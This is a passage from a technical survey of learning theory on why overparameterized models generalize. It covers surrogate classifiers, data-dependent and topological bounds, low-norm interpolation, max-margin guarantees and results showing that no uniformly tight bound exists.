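They give two ways to build a surrogate. The first is for linear regression with more features than examples, where the labels contain random noise of variance σ² and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit them exactly. The surrogate is what the learner would have found from the same inputs with noiseless labels. Its average squared error against the noisy labels is about σ² on both training and fresh data, so its gap is small, whereas the original has zero training error.

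Negrea and colleagues bound the remaining part, the harm that fitting the noise does on fresh data, using an earlier analysis of how the variance of the data is spread over different directions. They first claimed a result under slightly weaker conditions than that analysis, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version uses the same conditions. Nobody could compute this surrogate in practice, because it requires the noiseless labels.

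The second method is to forget part of the training data. Fix some information about the training set, redraw the rest at random and retrain. The surrogate is the resulting random classifier. Averaged over training sets, its true error is exactly that of the original, so the difference term disappears. For an interpolating classifier h with surrogate Q, this leaves

average err_D(h) = average err_S(Q) + average ( err_D(Q) − err_S(Q) ).

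Negrea and colleagues apply this to a version of Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial learner whose inputs are strings of bits. The bad data set is the training inputs with every bit flipped. The surrogate uses the training inputs with the first k bits of each redrawn at random. Its average error on the bad data set is about 2^(−k), because a redrawn input rarely matches the original in all k bits. For 1,000 inputs of 100 bits, redrawing 20 bits gives a bound of 0.014 on the original learner's average true error, while redrawing only 10 gives a useless bound of about 15.

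Negrea and colleagues point out that forgetting everything about the training set gives a small uniform bound but does not explain generalization. The surrogate is then the same for every training set, and the equation reduces to the average true error being equal to itself. Forgetting nothing is equally uninformative, because the surrogate is then the original classifier. In the linear example, redrawing only the noise vectors and keeping all the signals and labels still amounts to forgetting everything, since w₁ never varies. The direct calculation above avoids this circularity.

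Neither construction is for a neural network. Bachmann and colleagues tried to separate a clean part from the spheres network, but this failed at small sample sizes, so a suitable surrogate may be hard to find even when the data distribution is known.

### Letting the family depend on the data

Let W_S be the set of weight settings that one training run visits, for instance during its last 5,000 steps. The aim is to bound the largest gap in W_S, because this bound covers the final network without simplifying it. Ordinary uniform convergence does not apply because W_S depends on the training data. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the lookup table for the same reason.

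Bounds for such sets therefore include a charge for their dependence on the data. Leroux and colleagues show that most of them follow the template

largest gap in W_S ≲ √( ( C(W_S) + I + ln(1/δ) ) / m ),

where C measures the complexity of the set, I measures how strongly it depends on the training data, and ≲ hides constants.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, obtained a general bound by applying PAC-Bayes to whole sets of classifiers instead of single ones:

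1. Before seeing the data, choose a prior distribution P over sets of weight settings. A set drawn from P is independent of the data, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to it.
2. After training, let Q be the distribution of the set that the algorithm visits on this training set.
3. Pay KL(Q‖P) for moving from P to Q.

For losses between 0 and 1, this bounds the average over Q of the largest gap by

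2 × (average Rademacher complexity of the set) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + 9λ/(8m),

for any λ > 0 fixed in advance. Another version covers the one set that training actually visited, with the logarithm of a ratio of probability densities in place of the divergence.

The complexity term can be small even when nothing is known about the set's shape. For 5,000 weight settings and 50,000 examples, the finite-set bound on Rademacher complexity limits this term to at most about 0.037. The penalty for data dependence is harder to keep small. Even with the best λ, the other terms stay below 0.1 only if KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) is at most about 111 nats (160 bits), so the prior would have to be an extremely good prediction of the training run.

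Several later bounds use the total mutual information between the data and the visited set. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which some joint event is more likely than it would be if the two were independent. It is infinite in the linear example, because the noise weights always equal the signed sum of the training noise vectors, which would have probability zero if the weights and data were independent. These bounds are therefore infinite there, although the classifier is almost always right on fresh data.

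### Measuring the shape of a training run

Most work in this area has tried to improve the complexity term. Early bounds used fractal dimension, which describes how quickly the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. A line has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. But a real training run visits only finitely many weight settings, and any finite set has dimension 0.

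Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the dimension with two quantities that make sense for finite sets:

- The lifetime sum is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have a lifetime sum of 3. A more general version raises each length to a power α before adding.
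- The positive magnitude is roughly the number of points that one can tell apart at a chosen scale s. Two points at distance r count as 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which rises from 1 when they coincide towards 2 when they are far apart.

The distance between two networks can be the distance between their weights or the average difference between their losses on the training examples. Both distances appear inside a logarithm in the bounds.

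To test these measures, Andreeva and colleagues started from trained networks and continued training for 5,000 steps with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They compared each measure with the gap between the worst test error during the run and the final training error. Kendall's τ is the fraction of pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in opposite orders. With the loss-based distance, the values were:

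| Network and data | Fractal dimension | Lifetime sum | Positive magnitude, s = √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.35 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other two are graph networks. A τ of 0.86 means that the lifetime sum ordered about 93% of pairs correctly. However, τ depends on which distance is used. With ordinary distance between weights, the lifetime sum for ViT had a τ of 0.76 overall but −0.31 when only the batch size varied.

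The experiment produces rankings but no numerical bound on the error. Andreeva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to compute the information term for such networks, and that their goal was to show a correlation.

The correlations may also come from the training settings. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, examined the older dimension measures on networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. For a seven-layer network on MNIST, the two versions of the dimension had τ values of 0.61 and 0.71 with the gap. The learning rate divided by the batch size, which one knows before training starts, had a τ of −0.90. Among MNIST networks with the same batch size, their tests usually found no significant link between dimension and gap after accounting for the learning rate. (With a limited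 number of runs, this does not prove that there is none.)

Tan and colleagues also deliberately produced bad networks by training first on random labels and then on the true ones. For a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the bad networks had lower dimensions despite their larger gaps. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the bad networks had higher dimensions, as expected. The dimension also failed to track the gap when the width of a convolutional network changed. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the information term could be larger for the bad networks. But a measure that omits this term can rank the wrong network as better. Tan and colleagues did not test lifetime sums or positive magnitude.

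A more recent measure depends on how training stretches and shrinks small differences in the weights. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent often keeps moving around a bounded region instead of settling at a point. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the **sharpness dimension** of this region using λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the average logarithms of the largest stretching factors that one update can have anywhere in the region. The dimension is the number of these terms that can be added in order before the total falls below zero, plus the sum of those terms divided by the absolute value of the next one. For 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two terms sum to 0.1 and adding the third would make the total negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25.

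The theorem bounds the largest gap in terms of this dimension, which under its assumptions is below the number of weights. The dimension may still exceed the number of examples, so the bound may not be useful. A direction in which the loss is flat has a stretching factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it can add a full unit to the dimension. Large networks have many nearly flat directions. The bound in the main theorem also retains the information term.

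In experiments on a small MNIST network with 12,960 weights, the sharpness dimension tracked the gap better than lifetime sums, which correlated with it only weakly, and fractal dimensions, which failed to track it. On a larger network, its advantage depended on the correlation measure used. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations across three optimizers. These experiments compare rankings and do not evaluate the bound.

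### Replacing information with stability

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) removes the information term by assuming that the visited set changes little when one training example changes. The assumption compares two runs of the algorithm that use the same random choices on training sets differing in one example. For any rule that selects a network from the first run, there must be a matching network in the second whose loss differs by at most β on average over the random choices. This must hold for every possible test example.

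If we swap J training examples for fresh ones, the visited set no longer depends on the J originals, and ordinary symmetrization applies to them. The swap costs a multiple of Jβ. For J that divides m, the result is

average largest gap ≤ 2 × (average Rademacher complexity on J fresh examples) + 2Jβ.

Increasing J lowers the first term and raises the second. The best J gives a bound of order β^(1/3), times a factor that depends on the set's complexity. If β falls as 1/m, the bound falls as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. The bound holds on average over training sets, not with high probability.

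Of the bounds in this group, only this one has been estimated numerically on real networks. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for 500 steps on new examples. For ViT on CIFAR-100, the estimated bounds were between 68% and 105%, while the largest gaps were between 6% and 13%. For GraphSage on MNIST, the bounds were between 48% and 76% and the gaps were about 5%. Given the number of classes, most of these bounds are informative if the training error is low. The calculation used only the number of weight settings visited, not the topological measures.

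They are also not certificates, because nobody can check the stability condition on every possible example. The experiment instead estimated β from 500 held-out examples, and Tuci, Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is too optimistic. Those 500 examples could have given a better guarantee directly. The finite-family bound shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error of every network among 500 visited is at most its held-out error plus 0.096. Because fine-tuning started from a trained network, the paper's bound also does not explain what that network had already learned.

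In the linear example, the classifier mislabels a training example whose noise has been negated, but a classifier trained without the original example almost certainly labels it correctly. Changing one training example can therefore change the loss on this input from 1 to 0, so β is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Held-out examples would almost never reveal this, so the estimate can be far too low. The bad data set still causes trouble because the condition requires stability on every possible input, even though the proof no longer compares unrelated training sets. A condition that averages over fresh examples would avoid the problem, and Tuci, Bastian and colleagues suggest extending other notions of stability to sets as future work.

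### Noise in directions that do not affect predictions

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) also divide what a network learns into signal and noise, but they do not use uniform convergence. They apply this division to the network's outputs on the training set, listed as one long vector. Training can move this vector easily in some directions and not at all in others, because every output depends on the same weights. The directions in which training reduced the loss form the **signal channel**, and those in which it had no effect form the **reservoir**.

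Errors in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on any test set. An error can influence predictions only by changing the weights, and in a reservoir direction, the changes that different training examples would make to the weights cancel exactly throughout training. This holds for the original network, even if its internal features change substantially during training.

Litman and Guo describe harmless overfitting as label noise trapped in the reservoir. But under squared loss, an error in the reservoir does not change the weights, so training cannot remove it. A network that fits every label exactly therefore has no error there, and the noise it has fitted lies in the signal channel.

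A separate theorem covers this fitted noise. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to the training time T. In a noise direction, the effect is only of order

T/√m + √(ηT/b),

where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. The first term comes from noise that persists because the training set is finite, and the second from random variation between batches. The theorem assumes that the average update in that direction would vanish on fresh data and that changing two training examples barely affects it. These are much stronger conditions than those of the reservoir result.

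Litman and Guo turned the idea into a training rule that updates a weight only when its average gradient is large relative to the variation between examples. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps with this rule, compared with 29,450 with the standard optimizer AdamW. The speedup supports the distinction between consistent and inconsistent updates, but the experiment does not test the theorem's assumptions or give a bound on the error.

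The linear example follows the same pattern. After t of its 1,000 examples, the signal part of the output on a new input is 0.004t, while the noise part has a standard deviation of about 0.032√t. The two are equal after 64 examples, and by the end the signal is four times as large. But this noise cannot be in the reservoir, because it makes the classifier fail on the bad data set, and a reservoir direction has no effect on any input.

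## Exact fits with small norm or near-largest margin

Another way to let the family depend on the data is to admit only classifiers that fit the training set exactly. The guarantee then has the form

P( for every h in H with err_S(h) = 0, err_D(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

We fix H in advance, but the training set determines which of its members the guarantee covers. Bad data sets are then harmless, because the classifier trained on S misclassifies every point in the bad data set S′ and so is not one of the exact fits to S′ that the guarantee covers. One-sided and two-sided bounds also coincide, because the true error can't be lower than a training error of zero.

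Zhou and colleagues point out that this notion of uniform convergence is weaker but standard. Leslie Valiant used it for the first PAC-learning guarantees in 1984, and textbooks often start with it. The bound (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m for finite families has this form.

An exact fit can still predict badly, so H needs a further restriction. For linear regression, limiting the norm is enough, at least with Gaussian data. In some classification settings, the margin has to be almost as large as possible.

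### Low-norm fits in linear regression

Zhou and colleagues also proved a positive result for their junk-features model. In this model, the learner picks the exact fit with the smallest norm, and the lowest possible average squared error is σ², the variance of the label noise. Mikhail Belkin had said in a 2019 talk that no uniform bounds were tight enough to explain why such learners succeed, and that there was "no reason they should exist".

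Each useful coordinate has variance 1, and each input's junk coordinates form a vector of squared length about λ. The junk vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. If the i-th label contains noise e, the learner can fit it by adding e/λ times the i-th junk vector to the weights. This hardly changes any other prediction, on training or fresh data. It adds e²/λ to the squared length of the weights, or about σ²m/λ over m examples. With σ² = 1, m = 10,000 and λ = 100, the squared length is about 100, ignoring the useful weights.

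A limit on length alone is useless here. Among all weight vectors no longer than the learner's, the largest two-sided gap grows at least in proportion to √(m/λ). Zhou and colleagues expect the one-sided gap to grow in the same way. But if we keep only the exact fits with length at most α times the minimum, the largest average squared error tends to α²σ². The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Any exact fit equals the shortest one plus a vector v that is orthogonal to every training input. The squared lengths add up.
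2. Suppose the useful part of v has squared length q. The junk part must cancel its effect on all m training examples, which takes a squared length of about qm/λ. Only about λ/m of the squared length of v can therefore be in the useful coordinates, and the junk coordinates have almost no effect on fresh data.
3. The limit on length leaves (α² − 1)σ²m/λ for the squared length of v. This adds at most (α² − 1)σ² to the error of the shortest fit, which is close to σ².

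In the numerical example, a weight vector 10% longer than the minimum has an extra squared length of 21. Each extra unit adds at most 0.01 to the error, so the total error is at most 1.21. This is reassuring because practical algorithms seldom find the exact minimum. The error still approaches σ² for fits that exceed the minimum length by only a constant amount.

The calculation lets the number of junk coordinates go to infinity for each sample size m. When the labels are noisy, an exact fit needs many more coordinates than examples to bring its error close to σ². With d Gaussian coordinates, even the best exact fit, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, has an average squared error of σ²(d − 1)/(d − 1 − m). This is about 2σ² when d = 2m and 1.11σ² when d = 10m.

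### The same bound for all Gaussian inputs

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to Gaussian inputs with any pattern of variances. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most Λ has an average squared error of at most about

Λ²B²/m,

where B² is the average squared length of an input and Λ is at least the length of the true weights. This is the square of the Rademacher bound ΛB/√m. In the junk-features example it gives 100 × 100/10,000 = 1, which is σ².

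The leading constant has to approach 1, because a bound with even a factor of 2 could not show that the error approaches σ². An earlier result by Srebro and colleagues had almost the same form and applied to much more general data, but its constant was as large as 200,000 ln³m, or about 156 million for m = 10,000 examples.

Koehler and colleagues obtained the right constant from a theorem about Gaussian random matrices, the Gaussian minimax theorem. In outline:

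1. Take the difference between a weight vector and the true weights, and rescale it by the spread of the inputs in each direction. Call the result u. The average squared error is then ‖u‖² + σ². Fitting every label means that Zu = ξ, where Z is an m-by-d matrix of independent standard Gaussian variables and ξ is the vector of label noise.
2. The theorem allows one to replace Z by two random vectors, g with m entries and g′ with d entries. The condition Zu = ξ becomes ‖ ‖u‖g − ξ ‖ ≤ g′·u.
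3. The vectors g and ξ are almost orthogonal, with squared lengths of about m and mσ². The squared left-hand side is therefore about m(‖u‖² + σ²), which is m times the average squared error.
4. The error is thus at most (g′·u)²/m. For weights of length at most Λ, g′·u is at most about ΛB, apart from a smaller term due to the true weights.

Combined with an upper bound on the length of the shortest exact fit, this recovers conditions for fitting noise harmlessly that were already known from direct calculation. The number of directions with large variance must be small compared with m. The remaining variance must be spread over far more than m directions, and its total must be small compared with m if the true weights have constant length.

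Later papers relaxed the exact fit. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, covered predictors with any training error, and Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, allowed labels that do not follow a linear rule. Up to smaller terms, the bound for squared error becomes

√(average error on fresh data) ≤ √(average error on the training set) + ΛB/√m.

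If a learner in the junk-features model fits only a fraction t of each label's noise, the two terms on the right are (1 − t)σ and tσ, so the bound is σ² for every t. The true error is also σ². The 2022 paper also covers linear classifiers with the largest margin. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) added losses suited to fitting a ReLU to data. These results all require Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues expected a version to hold for other data but left deep networks as an open challenge.

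### The price of covering longer fits

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, measured how loose such bounds are in a model closer to a neural network. It is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, in which only the output weights are trained. They allowed weight vectors with a squared length of, for example, 1.5 times the minimum needed to fit the data, then compared three quantities as the number of examples per input coordinate, ρ, increased:

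| | Largest gap within the length limit | Largest error of an exact fit within the limit | Error of the shortest exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label noise | ρ^−0.5 | ρ^−1 | ρ^−2 |
| Label noise, after subtracting its variance | ρ^0.5 | constant | ρ^−1 |

Without label noise, ten times as much data reduces the bound over exact fits by a factor of 10, but the true error by a factor of 100. With label noise, the usual bound grows without limit and the bound over exact fits stays finite, but it never approaches the lowest possible error. (The exponents come from numerical fits to exact formulas for infinitely many random features. The proof of those formulas assumes some properties of random matrices that Yang and colleagues did not prove.)

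Koehler and colleagues reply that the allowance itself prevents convergence to the lowest error. In the junk-features model, allowing 1.5 times the minimum squared length raises the limit to 1.5σ². They suggest the gap might vanish if the allowance shrank towards 1. But at exactly 1 the family has a single member, and the bound is that member's true error. A uniform bound is informative only if it also covers longer fits, and Yang and colleagues' results show how much this loosens the bound.

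### Bounds that depend only on the trained weights

One can compute Λ²B²/m from the trained weights and the training inputs. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, show that the trained weights alone would not be enough. They consider bounds on the excess error, which is the average squared error minus its lowest possible value, that depend only on the trained weights, the number of examples and δ. These bounds may come from uniform convergence or any other argument, but they must hold for all distributions of bounded scale and grow by at most a constant factor when the number of examples doubles.

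For any such bound, they construct Gaussian input distributions on which the shortest exact fit has an excess error of order at most 1/√m. Yet at most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time. The proof compares two situations:

- In the first, the inputs are Gaussian with about m² coordinates, and the learner receives m examples. No input ever repeats, and the shortest exact fit is nearly optimal.
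- In the second, only 2m different inputs exist, drawn beforehand from the same Gaussian distribution. The learner receives about 1.39m examples, which include about half of the possible inputs, some more than once. For repeated inputs it fits the average label. About 35% of the possible inputs appear exactly once, and for these it reproduces a single noisy label. On a fresh label for such an input, its expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ², so the excess error is at least about 0.35σ².

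The shortest fit depends only on the distinct inputs and their average labels. Bartlett and Long choose the label noise in the first situation so that these inputs and averages have the same distribution in both situations, apart from small random variation in the number of distinct inputs. The trained weights therefore have nearly the same distribution in both. A bound that is valid in the second situation must be large, so it is also large in the first, where the true excess error is tiny.

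This does not contradict the bound for exact fits. Koehler and colleagues point out that the bounds ruled out do not use the training error, which differs between the two situations. In the second, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so the trained weights do not fit the data exactly and leave a training error of about 0.28σ². The inputs in the second situation are also not Gaussian, so Koehler and colleagues' theorem would not apply anyway.

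### Classifiers with nearly the largest margin

In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Margalit Glasgow, Colin Wei, Mary Wootters and Tengyu Ma study classification with correct labels. Their linear setting is essentially Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example on a different scale. Each input is yμ + ξ, where y is the label, μ is a fixed vector of length 1, and ξ is random noise of length r, orthogonal to μ, in about d dimensions. The ratio

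κ = m/r²

measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the linear example has r² = 8,000 on this scale, so κ = 1/8.

Take weight vectors of length 1, and let the margin of a classifier be its smallest margin on any training example. Two directions matter most:

- The signal direction μ has margin 1 and never makes a mistake.
- The noise direction, the sum of the vectors yξ over the training set scaled to length 1, has a margin of about 1/√κ, or 2.83. On fresh examples it only guesses.

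The classifier with the largest margin mixes the two, with weights of 0.33 on the signal and 0.94 on the noise. Its margin is 0.33 + 2.67 = 3. On a fresh example, the signal still contributes 0.33, but the noise contributes only about ±0.08. The signal is again four standard deviations from zero, so the true error is about 0.004%.

Any classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest also predicts well. The smallest margin is at most the average margin, which depends only on the angle between the classifier and the best mixture, so a classifier with 99% of the largest margin must lie within about 8 degrees of the best mixture. Its signal weight is then at least 0.20, and its true error is at most about 1.2%.

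But 94% of the largest margin is not enough, because the noise direction alone achieves that. If we reverse the sign of the signal weight in the best mixture, the margin falls to 2.67 − 0.33 = 2.33, or 78% of the maximum. This reversed classifier fits the whole training set but gets almost every fresh example wrong. At κ = 1/3, its margin is exactly half the largest.

Glasgow and colleagues call their guarantee an extremal margin bound. For κ between fixed positive limits and enough dimensions per example, there is a constant ε such that, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−m), every classifier with at least 1 − ε of the largest margin has a true error of at most

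e^(−κ²d/(36m)) + e^(−m/8).

The constants in this formula are conservative. With 1,000 examples and κ = 1/8, it requires about 23 million dimensions to reach 0.004%, while the best mixture reaches 0.004% with one million.

Ordinary margin bounds cannot capture such an abrupt change. Suppose a bound on the gap has the form G/γ^p, where γ is the margin and G and p are constants. If it holds for the reversed classifier, it must be about 1 or more at γ = 2.33. At γ = 3 it is still at least about 0.78 for p = 1 and 0.60 for p = 2, although the classifier with the largest margin is almost always right.

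### One-sided bounds that must serve two distributions

The reversed classifier is bad but does perfectly on the training set, so one-sided uniform convergence fails too. This failure is more serious than the two-sided counterexample, in which a good classifier does badly on one particular sample. As Bartlett and Long put it, such a counterexample matters for someone who wants to guarantee that a classifier is *poor*.

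For a single distribution, one could exclude the reversed classifiers from H in advance. Glasgow and colleagues therefore require the same H and the same bound to work for a class of distributions. Two are enough, one in which the signal is yμ and one in which it is −yμ. The argument is:

1. Draw a training set S from the first distribution, and reverse the signal in every example while keeping the noise and the label. The result, S′, is distributed like a training set from the second distribution.
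2. H must be useful for the second distribution, so it contains the classifier trained on S′ with probability at least 3/4.
3. This classifier has learned the reversed signal. If κ < 1, the noise contribution outweighs the signal, and the classifier still labels all of S correctly. On fresh data from the first distribution, it is almost always wrong.
4. The uniform bound for the first distribution may fail on at most a quarter of training sets. For about half of all training sets, then, the bound holds and H contains the reversed classifier, so the bound must be close to 1.

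Giving each classifier its own value would not help if the value depended only on the classifier, because the same classifier can fit a training set from either distribution but has very low error under one and very high error under the other.

Glasgow and colleagues justify the extra requirement by saying that the designer of a bound would not know the true distribution but might know what kind of problem it is. The requirement is mild if the aim is a guarantee, because someone who already knew the direction of the signal would have nothing left to learn in this problem, and the proof assumes only that its sign is unknown. The requirement is easier to dispute if the aim is to explain afterwards why training succeeded on one particular distribution. But tailoring the family to that distribution brings back the one-sided bound, which is small but explains nothing.

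### A guarantee for every member without uniform convergence

The extremal margin bound covers infinitely many classifiers, and its stated probability is that the bound holds for all of them at once. Uniform convergence still fails for every fixed family of classifiers used for both distributions. The two results are compatible because the set of classifiers the bound covers depends on the training set. For example, a classifier trained on S has the largest possible margin on S but only 78% of the largest possible margin on S′, so the bound covers it when the training set is S but not when it is S′.

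Low-norm exact fits are similar. In both cases, one can state the guarantee for all weight vectors at once, as a rule that any vector meeting a certain condition on the training set predicts well. In the linear example, the largest margin is almost the same for every training set, so the condition could even be a fixed threshold, such as a margin of at least 2.97. The usual definition of uniform convergence is stricter because it requires a small gap for every member of the family, including classifiers that fit the data but do not meet the condition.

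A reviewer of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper asked whether a small penalty on the weights would make uniform convergence bounds work. For the linear setting, Glasgow and colleagues note that minimizing the logistic loss with a weak penalty on squared weights leads to the largest-margin classifier, for which the uniform bound still fails. In the linear example, a margin of 1 requires weights of length 1 along the signal direction but only 0.35 along the noise direction, so a penalty on length favours memorizing the noise.

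### A small neural network, and stronger signals

Glasgow and colleagues' second setting is a version of the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. The signal is one of four vectors, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal. The label is +1 for μ₁ and −μ₁, and −1 for μ₂ and −μ₂. The classifier is a two-layer network with fixed output weights of ±1 and the activation function max(0, z)^h, where h is between 1 and 2.

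Two thresholds for κ divide the outcomes. The lower one simplifies to 2^(1+2/h) − 4, and the upper one is 4. For h = 1.5:

- Below 1.04, some network with almost the largest margin has a true error of exactly 1/2.
- Above 1.04, every network with almost the largest margin predicts well, provided the noise in each coordinate is small.
- Between 1.04 and 4, one-sided uniform bounds are nevertheless close to 1.

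In the linear setting, the corresponding thresholds are 0 and 1. With the ordinary ReLU (h = 1), both XOR thresholds equal 4, so Glasgow and colleagues do not expect an intermediate region. Their clearest neural network example therefore depends on an unusual activation function.

All these theorems require the dimension to be at least a constant multiple of the number of examples. Ordinary uniform convergence should work when there are far more examples than dimensions, and the range in between remains open. It is also not certain that gradient descent finds a network with almost the largest margin in the XOR setting.

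*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) studies two-layer networks with the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The data have a linear signal, and some training labels are wrong. The paper proves that gradient descent on the hinge loss, which penalizes margins below 1, fits all the labels in finitely many steps. Gradient descent finds weights that are at most a constant factor larger than those of a largest-margin linear classifier, after adjusting for the network's width.

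The noise direction reaches only 1/√(1 + κ) of the largest margin, which is 94% at κ = 1/8 and 10% at κ = 99. Coming within a constant factor of the largest margin would therefore not be enough at κ = 1/8, but with a strong enough signal, even a moderately large margin requires using the signal. Karhadkar and colleagues assume such a signal. They prove low error when the signal's share of an input's squared length is at least a constant divided by the number of wrong labels, which keeps κ above a constant. When the share is at most of order 1/d, the error is at least 1/8. Their result requires d to grow only in proportion to m, whereas earlier results for such networks required it to grow at least as fast as m² ln m.

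Ordinary margin bounds remain useful for some highly structured data. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves width-independent margin bounds for two-layer sine and ReLU networks learning addition modulo a fixed number. Trained ReLU networks achieve much larger margins than the paper's construction guarantees, with fewer hidden units.

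## Can one bound be tight for every algorithm and distribution?

Koehler and colleagues' bound for low-norm exact fits assumes Gaussian inputs. The norm and margin bounds for deep networks assume much less, and most of them hold for every data distribution and training algorithm. A large experimental comparison in 2020 found no published bound that was also close to the true error throughout that range. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no such bound exists when the family is large relative to the training set, so a more careful proof or a better complexity measure would not help.

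### Tightness and estimation

Let C(h, S) be a complexity measure computed from a classifier h and a training set S, and write A(S) for the classifier that algorithm A returns. The measure gives a **uniformly tight** bound for a family H if, for every algorithm A that returns members of H and every distribution D that some member of H labels perfectly,

err_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S) − ε ≤ err_D(A(S)) ≤ err_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S)

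with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05, a bound of 0.12 would mean that the true error is between 0.07 and 0.12. "Uniformly" refers here to algorithms and distributions, whereas uniform convergence is uniform over classifiers. The definition excludes held-out data, because C may use only the trained classifier and its training set.

A family is **estimable** if some function E(h, S) comes within ε of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ for every such algorithm and distribution. Unlike a bound, an estimate may be too low. A uniformly tight bound is an estimate with accuracy ε, so a family that is not estimable has no uniformly tight bound. Conversely, adding ε to an estimate gives a bound that is at most 2ε too high.

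Gastpar and colleagues also define "overparameterized" without counting weights. In their definition, one distribution is chosen at random from a finite list, and m examples are drawn from it. The setting is overparameterized if every algorithm, even one designed for this list, has a true error of at least α with probability at least β. More common definitions, such as having a VC dimension well above m, usually imply this one. But the new definition depends on the list as well as the family. If the list contains only CIFAR-10 with its true labels, the setting is not overparameterized for any architecture that can represent those labels, because an algorithm could always return the correct classifier.

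### A learner that minimizes the bound

No single bound can be tight for every algorithm and distribution. To see why, suppose for simplicity that the bound always holds, and let h_D be the correct labelling for distribution D.

1. Consider the learner that returns, among all exact fits in H, the one with the smallest value of C.
2. Its training error is zero, so its true error is at most C for the classifier it returns.
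3. The correct labelling h_D also fits the data exactly. The learner chose the smallest value, so its true error is at most C(h_D, S).
4. The setting is overparameterized, so for some distribution on the list this learner has a true error of at least α with probability at least β.
5. For that distribution, C(h_D, S) is then at least α too, although h_D makes no mistakes. The bound is too high by at least α for an algorithm that always returns h_D.

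A uniformly tight bound would be near zero for the correct labelling. An algorithm that minimized the bound would then learn every distribution on the list, which is impossible by assumption.

### Half as many examples as the VC dimension

This argument finds one bad combination of algorithm and distribution, and the main theorem finds many. Let H have VC dimension d, and take d points that it shatters. Draw inputs uniformly from these points, and choose one of the 2^d labellings at random as the correct one. Now compare two algorithms:

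- The lucky algorithm happens to favour the correct labelling and returns it. Its true error is zero.
- The random algorithm returns any labelling that fits the sample, with equal probability. On points outside the sample, it is only guessing.

Given only the sample, every labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the correct one. The pair (h, S) therefore has the same distribution for both algorithms, so no function of h and S can distinguish them.

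With d = 1,000 and m = 500, the sample contains about 394 different points, since some repeat. The random algorithm mislabels about half of the other 606, so its true error is about 30%. An estimate of 15% is wrong by 15 percentage points in both cases, and any other estimate is worse in one of them. The theorem simplifies the calculation by treating all m examples as different points. Apart from terms that vanish for large d, every estimator misses by at least

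(d − m) / (4d)

about half the time or more for at least one of the two kinds of algorithm. At m = d/2 this is 1/8.

Unlike an estimate, a valid upper bound cannot fall between the values for the two algorithms. It must be at least about 30% to cover the random algorithm, so it is about 30 percentage points too high for the lucky one.

Gastpar and colleagues illustrate the problem for margin bounds with points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1, labelled by which side of a plane through the centre they lie on. The algorithm happens to favour the correct plane, so it makes no mistakes. But with 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the closest example typically lies only about 0.00001 from the plane. If the margin threshold γ is set to this distance, the complexity term 2/(γ√m) is about 5,000. A larger threshold does not help, because the term falls below 1 only when γ exceeds 0.063.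 That is more than six times the typical distance from the plane, so nearly every training example then counts as a mistake.

### Bounds that also use the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm can make it much easier to estimate test error. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, its training error is an accurate estimate of its test error by Hoeffding's inequality. A measure of how sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights cannot give good estimates for every algorithm, but it might for stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights.

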